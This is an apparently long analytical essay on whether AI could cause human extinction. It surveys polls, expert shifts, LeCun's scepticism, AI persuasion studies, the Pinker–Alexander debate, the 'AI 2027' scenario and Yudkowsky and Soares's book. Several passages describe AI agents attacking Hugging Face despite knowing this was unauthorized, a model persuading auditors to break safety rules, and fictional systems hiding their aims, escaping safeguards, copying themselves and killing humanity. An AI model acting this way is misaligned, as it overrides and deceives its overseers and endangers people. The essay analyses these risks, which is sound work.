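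The polling company YouGov asked a similar question several times after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By December 2024 this had fallen to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs, even though chatbots had become much better at language. YouGov (2025) then reported 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June. The April 2023 survey came a few weeks after the pause letter, and heavy news coverage probably explains its high figure at least as well as fluency does.

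An older poll also suggests that people did not need a fluent machine to distrust AI. In 1987, when ELIZA was still a fair example of a conversational program, 39 percent of Americans told the pollster Cambridge Reports that AI would do more harm than good. Monmouth University, which cited that result for comparison, found 41 percent in 2023. The share who expected more good than harm changed more, falling from 20 percent to 9 percent.

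Worry about extinction also seems shallow. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Both this poll and Pew's latest were taken before Coxon resigned that September.

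### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton and Bengio knew far more about language models than the public did, and both changed their minds within months of ChatGPT's release. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. PaLM, a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny, was part of the reason. Explaining a joke takes fluent language, but it is also a small test of understanding, because the writer has to work out what the listener expected and how the punch line upset it.

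His other reasons had little to do with how the models sounded. Hinton had spent decades trying to make computers learn more like brains, on the assumption that this would make them better. In 2023 he began to suspect that they already had the better method. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, while he put the largest language models at about a trillion at most. Yet a model knows far more facts than any one person, so its learning procedure seems to pack more into each connection. (It also needs far more text than a person hears in a lifetime, so by another measure the brain is still the better learner.)

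Digital models can also share what they learn, which worries Hinton regardless of how well they write. If 10,000 identical copies each read a different book and then combine the changes to their connections, every copy learns something from all 10,000 books. People have to pass on what they know in sentences, which is much slower.

Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. In a May essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, he argued that the brain is a biological machine, so nothing in principle prevents people from building its equal. He added that a computer that equaled the brain would have further advantages, such as speed and the ability to copy itself. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

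Bengio had already heard Russell make the argument from misalignment in 2019. ChatGPT mainly changed his view of how soon the capability premise might come true, and it gave little evidence about what goals such machines would have. LeCun saw the same systems and did not change his mind, so expertise and exposure to fluent machines are not enough to alarm someone.

### Capable machines that do not talk

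Some impressive AI systems that came before ChatGPT could not hold a conversation. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In the second game it made a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, work that later earned two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Both systems made headlines, but neither led hundreds of experts to sign a statement about extinction. In Pew's first survey, a year after AlphaFold's success, only 37 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI.

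This looks like good evidence that conversation matters, but ChatGPT differed from these systems in other ways. AlphaGo could only play Go and hardly anyone could use it, while ChatGPT could attempt almost any task involving text and anyone with a browser could try it for free. ChatGPT's wider range of tasks is a sensible reason to be more worried, regardless of how well it converses.

People who rely on conversation to judge how dangerous a machine is will also tend to overlook dangerous systems that can't converse. In 2022, researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate possible chemical weapons. It couldn't hold a conversation, and it caused far less public alarm than chatbots did.

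### Rival mind or friendly helper

Experiments on humanlike cues have had mixed results. In 2014 the psychologists Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator with a self-driving car. Those whose car also had a name, Iris, and a woman's voice trusted it more. In 2012 Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people reading about a supercomputer were more unnerved when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able to plan and act.

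The same words can reassure one person and alarm another. Suppose an office assistant program writes, "I moved your 8 a.m. meeting because I thought you'd be tired." One employee finds this considerate. Another is alarmed that a program is forming opinions about her and acting on them. Both take "I thought" as a sign of a mind, but they disagree about whether that mind is on their side. What the program controls probably matters too, since similar behavior would be more worrying in a program that controlled missiles than in one that managed a calendar.

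People can also like chatbots and worry about AI at the same time. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed American adults in May 2026 and found that most chatbot users were generally positive about the tools. Chatbots had helped them learn new things or given them better advice than friends or family might have. But 22 percent of users said they had felt manipulated, and 64 percent of adults thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024. Trust had risen for two years before that drop, while Pew's measure of concern stayed near its peak.

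A machine may even have more influence when people do not see a mind in it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people saw no point in arguing with something that could not hold an opinion, or whose opinion was fixed in advance. The questions were trivial, and people might argue harder about abortion or their own salary.

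None of these experiments asked about extinction. No published study appears to have changed only how human a system's language sounded, not its abilities, and then asked people how likely AI is to end humanity. The claim that ChatGPT's fluency made people fear extinction therefore rests on timing and on analogy with experiments about cars and imaginary supercomputers.

### LeCun on language and intelligence

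LeCun is confident that fluency misleads people. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 he argued, much as Mahowald and colleagues do, that command of language doesn't prove the rest of human intelligence is present. According to TechRadar's *Meta's AI chief is right to call AI fearmongering 'BS'*, he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." and said current systems were less intelligent than a cat.

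LeCun supports this by comparing the amount of data a language model learns from with the amount a child takes in by sight. A large model of that time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which at two bytes each comes to 20 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second. That adds up to more than 1,100 trillion bytes, over 50 times as much as the model received. He concludes that most of what a child knows about the world never gets written down.

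The comparison is weak because the number of bytes a system receives is a poor guide to how much it can learn. Most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to reason well.

LeCun's point about fluency is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI is dangerous because it talks well. It removes one reason to believe that models are intelligent, but doesn't show that they aren't. It also has little bearing on Hinton's argument about copies of a model sharing what they learn.

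The Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026) covers LeCun's remarks at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026. He made an exception for mathematics and software development, but said that in other fields current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He added that AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that it will improve gradually in many fields, and that with proper safety standards developing it is safer than building jet aircraft.

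These are very large exceptions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did it with software skills, and AI companies use the same skills to build their next systems. Mathematics matters less as a source of power, but it is strong evidence against the idea of replay, because models have helped to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. A defender of LeCun could answer that these two fields are special because a computer can check a proof or test a program, which lets developers train a model on its own successes without human text to copy. Nobody can check a military strategy that way. LeCun's remarks about language don't settle the serious question of whether skill in checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

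### Wrong answers in good prose

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google looked for simple things that the best models still get wrong. Their paper *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

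The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61 percent of the time. The much higher real figure suggests that each model's mistakes cluster in particular questions.

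Prose would not reveal any of this, because a model can write "There are three mugs without steam" as smoothly as the correct answer, which is four. Consistency also varied widely, from 18.6 percent to 92.4 percent among 12 representative models, all recent ones from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. *Humanity's First Exam* did not test whether readers notice such differences, but someone who judged these systems by their grammar would have little reason to expect so large a gap.

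The result partly supports LeCun, who says that AI does not understand the physical world well. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. But the questions are not a fair sample of everyday tasks, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it and the failure would look absurd. The test is good at finding weak spots, but it doesn't measure how often models make silly mistakes in ordinary use.

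The human advantage on text may already be gone. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations. Its makers used to say on their website that this average beat every model, including Claude Fable with 81.9 percent, but they have now crossed that sentence out.

Uneven performance can leave a model good enough to do damage but too unreliable to be safe. An attacker who can keep trying often needs to succeed only once, and all five top models solved every question at least once in four tries. A system that people trust to control a power grid has to be right every time. Unreliability does make a model less dangerous when a complicated plan for taking over the world allows only one attempt, because the model would probably fail at some simple step.

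### Language as a source of power

Fluent language affects how people judge AI, and it can also help a machine change what people believe and do. Persuasion is a useful test of LeCun's exceptions because a computer can't check an attempt to persuade the way it checks a proof.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

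| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

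AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters vanished, even though participants rated this version as more humanlike. They learned less from it and thought its arguments were weaker. AI's advantage seemed to come from the number of factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under these limits. The claims did not have to be true, since participants were hardly any more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

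Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they report that AI models could argue people into the theory as well as out of it, and that those persuaded to believe it trusted AI more afterwards. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at spreading conspiracies.

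These effects mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conditions were also unusually favorable to persuasion, because the participants were paid to sit through an argument with a stranger.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people simply use a chatbot. The researchers assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage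 point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Exposure probably explains part of the difference, since most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force anyone into an open argument, so experiments that assign people to such arguments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. If only one user in twenty chose to have such a conversation, and each of them moved by 21 points, the average shift across all users would be about 1 point.

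Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, is more cautious, saying that real influence may be harder to achieve. The eight-week experiment supports both of them on public opinion. It is less reassuring about undetected covert campaigns, which would leave little evidence either way.

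Mass opinion is also the wrong measure for the argument from misalignment. A political campaign has to persuade millions of voters, but an AI system trying to avoid shutdown might need to convince only one engineer, who already talks to it as part of the job. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it. Their experiments show that AI can shift a stranger's view of British policy by about 13 points in a quarter of an hour, but they did not test whether it can persuade a trained engineer to break a safety rule.

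## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander on how far machine intelligence can go

AI that out-argues champion debaters may go on to surpass people at almost everything, or it may stay excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended the sincerity of the warnings, argued about this in autumn 2026. On September 20, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates are a spectator sport, and repeated his claim that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous. Alexander answered on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker's much longer rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), followed on November 23.

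Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical review of the exchange, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree mainly about what sort of thing a very intelligent machine would be.

### Mechanism or quantity

Pinker first argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He adds that it needs knowledge about the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. In his view, people who fear superintelligence instead picture intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, then to clever people, and then to a machine that knows everything.

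A calculator and a navigation app both do things that once took intelligence, but a calculator made a million times faster still could not find the way to the airport. Animals seem to differ in the same way. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, dogs read human voices and gestures in ways chimpanzees cannot, and crows use tools in ways dogs cannot, so it makes little sense to ask which is the most intelligent.

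The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines the single scale of intelligence that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil use. A narrow system such as a chess program ranks below people on this scale, even though it beats them at chess, because people can do many more kinds of things. A machine could therefore climb the scale by adding one ability after another, with no mysterious power behind them.

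Alexander replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass us.

The last step does not follow from the others. Suppose the best human scores 100 on some broad test, and successive models score 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, closing half the gap each time. Each model beats the last, but none reaches 100. Alexander therefore has to show that progress won't level off below human ability. He agrees that it will level off somewhere, but says nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling at any particular point, such as just short of human level. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that machines will stop short of us, but it is no reason to think the ceiling is far above us.

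Games provide some evidence that machines need not stop improving at human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for alarm, notes that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating a professional to never losing to the best ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

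Pinker's view of intelligence is also less reassuring than it sounds. His 1997 book *How the Mind Works* describes the human mind as a collection of specialized mechanisms. That collection was enough to give our species power over all the others, so a machine with a better one might gain power over us, whether it relied on one general ability or a thousand separate ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already argued against Pinker that the idea of intellectual "superpowers" is coherent, in an exchange that New Savanna covered in *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022).

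### Abilities that improve together

If AI had to acquire its abilities one by one, superintelligence could take a very long time, but Alexander argues that abilities tend to come together. People who know a lot of words, for example, also tend to do well on puzzles about shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the g factor, and Pinker himself has written about it.

Alexander says researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and across animal species, but the evidence is uneven. Reader, Hager and Laland compared 62 primate species by how often scientists had reported them using tools, learning from one another or inventing new behavior. Species that ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the others. MacLean and colleagues, whom Alexander also cites, gave animals of 36 species two tests of self-control. In one, the animal had to reach around a transparent cylinder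 for food instead of grabbing straight at it. A study of self-control can't show that all mental abilities rise together, so Alexander is wrong to say that it confirms a general factor.

Even if the general factor of intelligence, g, is well established, it doesn't tell us how intelligent something can become. Arm length and leg length are correlated in people, but nobody concludes from this that someone could grow fifty feet tall. Pinker made a related point in 2022, comparing g to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of an engine but doesn't explain how a car moves. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to one of Alexander's earlier essays, introduces an imaginary "football quotient". Players who sprint well probably also tend to pass and shoot well, so a single number might predict who gets onto the team, but it wouldn't help anyone design a better player.

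Correlations among AI models are more relevant. Alexander says the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without being trained specifically for these extra skills. But nearly everything changed between GPT-2 and GPT-6, including the amount of text, the computing power and the effort developers put into particular skills. The skills could have improved together without one causing another, as the brakes, mileage and radios of cars did between 1976 and 2026.

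Alexander is right that some skills have appeared without training aimed at them. This matters because developers would then not have to master every field separately. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, for example, and the model could also translate and write simple programs. But the best models of 2026 still miscount coffee mugs in a picture, which fits Pinker's view that a system can be excellent at some problems and poor at others. Alexander's evidence strongly supports further improvement across many tasks, which makes superintelligence more plausible, but it doesn't show that the improvement will extend to almost every task.

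### Knowledge that has to come from the world

Pinker is right that thought cannot replace observation, but he defines superintelligence too strictly when he describes it as "perfect omniscience". A chess program beats every human without calculating how every possible game would turn out.

Suppose a research project needs 20 experiments, one after another, each taking three months and followed by a month of thinking. People need 80 months. A machine that thinks instantly needs 60, which saves only a quarter of the time. If the machine also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only 10, it finishes in 30 months. Good judgment helps more than speed here, but the project still takes at least as long as the experiments do.

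Sometimes a machine can do a lot without new experiments. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over some 50 years. Existing data in other fields may contain just as much that people have missed, although people had to collect that data first.

In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker that grew out of an article on diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that each further gain is worth less than the one before. In weather forecasting, for example, if errors double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by less than a week.

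In a contest, though, a limited advantage can be decisive. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent under the Elo system can expect to score about 91 percent of the points while playing far from perfectly. Extra intelligence may help a machine as little as it helps a weather forecaster or as much as it helps a chess player, depending on the task. Developing a new pathogen takes laboratory work, while finding a flaw in another company's software mostly takes thought and quick tests.

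### Understanding people and obeying them

Pinker had already made several of his other objections in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Much as Zador and LeCun do, he argued that being intelligent is different from wanting power. He also thought the disaster scenarios contradict themselves, because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. They also require a machine smart enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions.

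Chatbots have partly proved Pinker right about what a machine would understand. A modern model asked for as many paperclips as possible understands that nobody wants to be turned into one. But understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee obedience. Evolution gave people a sex drive because it led to children, and people who know this use contraception anyway. Alexander, as Robbins summarizes him, thinks a machine can have goals that go beyond its builders' intentions. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized, so misunderstanding the rules can't explain what they did.

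Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether machines might suffer, though a machine could be dangerous without feeling anything. According to Robbins, Pinker calls concern about machine suffering "depraved", while Alexander compares people who dismiss it to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anesthesia.

### Limits that did not hold

Alexander also accuses Pinker of believing, at every stage since GPT-2 was new in 2019, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 both men joined an email debate about whether larger language models would keep improving. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by its blunders.

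Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 failed at problems such as counting the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to solve these problems, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, solved them easily.

In April 2022 Gary Marcus also wrote on Twitter that "compositionality is the wall". Compositionality is the ability to combine parts into a whole with the right relations between them. An image generator had just failed in all ten attempts to draw a red cube and a blue cube arranged as described. That June, Alexander bet a reader that image generators would manage similar scenes within three years, including a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. He claimed victory after three months, but this was premature because it was debatable whether the pictures met the terms. OpenAI's GPT-4o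 met them before the deadline.

In 2023 Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By at least one measure, AI has improved exponentially. METR reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

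In fairness to Pinker and Marcus, a model that stops failing on a famous example may still have the underlying weakness, because developers can train it on the examples that critics publish. That explanation is much harder to apply to the mathematical results of autumn 2026. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the standard equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. It was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics and had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The answer could not have been in the model's training text, because nobody had written it down.

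This is strong evidence against any ceiling well below the best human mathematicians. It bears less on Pinker's claim about observation, because mathematicians do not need to observe the world to prove a theorem. AlphaGo Zero had a similar advantage, since it could generate its own experience from the rules of Go alone. Neither success shows that a machine can do without slow experiments in biology or engineering.

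In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the direction AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. He notes that people who expect superintelligence soon are making claims about all three. Their record on direction since 2019 is much better than Pinker's or Marcus's, but their forecasts of speed need to be checked separately.

### The same test for "AI 2027"

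Some of these forecasts are too vague to test. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, quote Elon Musk, who said early in 2026 that "we might have" AI smarter than any human by the end of the year. Less than a month remains, and the best models still fail some visual questions that most people find easy. But because Musk said "might", his forecast can't be strictly wrong.

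"AI 2027" is far more specific. Alexander co-wrote it with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, which published it in April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its research. The agents include superhuman programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

The story's general picture of 2025 and 2026 has held up fairly well. AI agents went from clumsy assistants to serious programmers, and AI companies use them to build the next systems. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself for a time, and in reality the model that solved Navier–Stokes was an internal one. A whistleblower in the story sets off public alarm in October 2027, and Coxon's resignation had a similar effect about a year earlier.

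However, coding agents improved more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. It expected them to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5 percent that August. When the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 forecasts, it found that measurable progress had been roughly two thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, the 32 months between publication and the end of 2027 would become 48, and superintelligence would arrive in spring 2029. But progress could easily speed up or slow down.

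Two of the political and commercial forecasts look worse. The story gives one American company a clear lead, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together. It also has China combine its AI research into a single national effort in mid-2026, but Chinese companies still compete with one another. The most important forecasts are about 2027, so nobody can judge them yet.

Pinker makes the forecast sound more imminent than it was. Right after discussing the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, he writes that the forecast's most likely year is 2027, "about six weeks from now". But 2027 was the forecast's most likely year for AI to reach general human-level ability. The killing in the story happens in 2030, as the passage at the top of Pinker's article shows.

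The most likely year can also be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 percent chance, 2028 12 percent, 2029 10 percent, and every other year less. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event has an 85 percent chance of not happening that year. Pinker does mention that the authors' median dates, by which they gave the event a 50 percent chance of having happened, were somewhat later.

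The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down, rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning, and humanity survives. In the other, researchers find signs that their best system is working against them, but the company carries on for fear of losing to China. The system designs a successor that secretly serves the system's aims instead of the company's. The successor seems obedient and is extremely useful, so people give it more and more authority. It cures most diseases and ends poverty while conspiring with its Chinese counterpart. The two produce a joint successor, Consensus-1, which covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle, Consensus-1 infects nearly everyone with slow-acting biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

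Consensus-1's long wait partly answers an objection of Pinker's. In *Enlightenment Now* he compared an AI without human cooperation to a brain in a vat. Robbins reports that Pinker still regards AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance. It is good insurance for now, because an AI that killed everyone today would shut down soon after the power stations did. But Consensus-1 strikes only when robots can do the necessary work. Alexander expects people to hand over that much control voluntarily, while Pinker doesn't. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a problem.

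The plan also depends on an AI hiding its real aims for more than two years while governments and companies work with it every day. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their managers' notice for only days after the attack began, even though OpenAI had left its best monitoring switched off. A superintelligence would presumably hide much better, but nobody has seen one. This part of the story therefore assumes that enough intelligence would make such long deception possible, which is the kind of extrapolation Pinker objects to.

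### From capability to extinction

In a 2023 email reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker complained that the argument for extinction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". A long chain of uncertain steps is less probable than any one of them, which is why Carlsmith multiplies his six estimates. But ignorance about a step is not a reason to put its probability near zero, and new evidence can strengthen a step that used to look weak. The capability premise, for example, is much stronger now than it was in 2022.

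Suppose that in 2022 a skeptic saw a 20 percent chance that machines would surpass people by 2050, and a 5 percent chance that those machines would then kill everyone. That makes 1 percent overall. A concerned researcher put the same two chances at 80 and 30 percent, which makes 24 percent. By late 2026 the skeptic has seen the mathematical proofs and raises the first figure to 80 percent. The skeptic's overall estimate is now 4 percent, four times what it was but still only a sixth of the researcher's. (Alexander's own estimate, according to Pinker, has ranged from one in five to one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".)

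The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about what goals machines would have and whether people could stop them. Mistakes about trophies and cubes are not evidence about either question. Similarly, if a superhuman AI programmer appears on schedule in March 2027, that will be a good reason to trust the AI Futures Project's next forecast about programming, but a much weaker reason to think the AI is plotting against us.

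Capability somewhat affects the other premises. A model that can solve Navier–Stokes might help researchers find dangerous flaws in other models, which would make defeat less likely. It might also be better at hiding its own flaws. Evidence that AI is improving quickly does not show which effect will be larger.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to grade fairly. Marcus accepts that AI poses many real risks but says it will not kill all humans by 2030. If he is wrong, nobody will be left to record the error. Anyone checking predictions of survival will therefore only see them succeed, which makes an unbroken record of survival weaker evidence than it looks.

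## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the RAND study: how could everyone die?

A machine that surpassed people at everything would still need a way to kill them all. The best-known attempt to explain why it would succeed is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die.

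Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also makes it act as if it wants things, though only in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win. Those wants may not match what the trainers intended, just as evolution favored people who survived and reproduced but produced people who crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with equally unplanned goals would see little use in keeping us around, and that fighting it would be like sending cavalry from 1825 against a modern army.

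This is the argument from misalignment with "may" and "could" replaced by "will". Bensinger and colleagues report that the Institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon. To get 90 percent from the argument's four premises, each must be about 97 percent likely given the ones before it. Kraus thinks this confidence is premature, because nobody knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would win, or how the world will have changed by the time one exists.

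### The story of Sable

Three chapters of the book follow a fictional AI named Sable. It evades its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and turns itself into a true superintelligence. It then invents microscopic factories that can copy themselves and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this story illustrates the book's earlier arguments, on which their case rests. They do not present it as a forecast. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, points out that any particular path becomes very unlikely after the writers have made a few choices. If a story has ten turns and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that events will follow it exactly is only about 11 percent. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the same site, sketches other beginnings. In one, progress stalls for years before someone finds a better algorithm. In another,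 AI improves slowly and mostly works, until on an ordinary Tuesday the world passes the point where machines could push people aside.

This is a reasonable defense against critics who object to details of the plot, but it means the story can't support the claim that nearly all paths lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a hundred stories might be more convincing than one.

Kraus's bigger objection is that the world around Sable doesn't adapt to AI. At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, no meaningful AI regulation exists, and nobody ever suspects that an AI caused the plague. AI did help prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but by then there were safety tests, some AI laws and a worried public. The story's intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks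 on human hackers, whereas Hugging Face recognized in July that its attackers were AI agents, even before anyone knew whose they were.

### The step that Marcus finds missing

Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will do so soon, and he says they are not yet superintelligent, though they presumably will be eventually. For the sake of argument, he sets aside these objections and the possibility of unplugging the machines. He still asks how a motive and a superior intellect would lead to the death of every human being, and he says he has never seen a concerned researcher answer that with any sophistication. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far but finds its account of extinction unconvincing. In his view, people who expect a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work and constantly underestimate humanity.

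Marcus does not dismiss the book altogether. His *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* advises readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Other critics doubt the same step. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* says the weakest link in the argument is the claim that a superintelligence could become powerful enough to kill everyone. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, notes that AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but that whether human extinction would follow is more controversial among them.

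The objection is strong because a plan to kill everyone may fail if it misses a few thousand people, and the more than eight billion people alive are spread across almost every climate, some of them on remote islands. The book describes a method, but the decisive step relies on microscopic factories that nobody knows how to build, so readers can't check whether it would work.

### Predicting a defeat without predicting the moves

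Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody needs to know the method to predict the outcome. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they write that people who play the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would require playing at least as well, but can easily predict that they will lose. An amateur rated 2,000 points below Stockfish could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Adding more players might not help either. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that all the world's grandmasters, working together with a day for each move, would still lose to DeepMind's AlphaZero.

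This is a good answer to anyone who won't believe in a danger until someone describes it exactly, because a guided missile could have killed a cavalry officer in 1825 even though he could not have described one.

But chess starts with equal forces. If Stockfish has only a king and three pawns against a full set, an ordinary player can beat it. A newly built superintelligence would also start at a disadvantage, with no army, mines or factories of its own. How well the comparison works depends on how much people have already handed over to AI.

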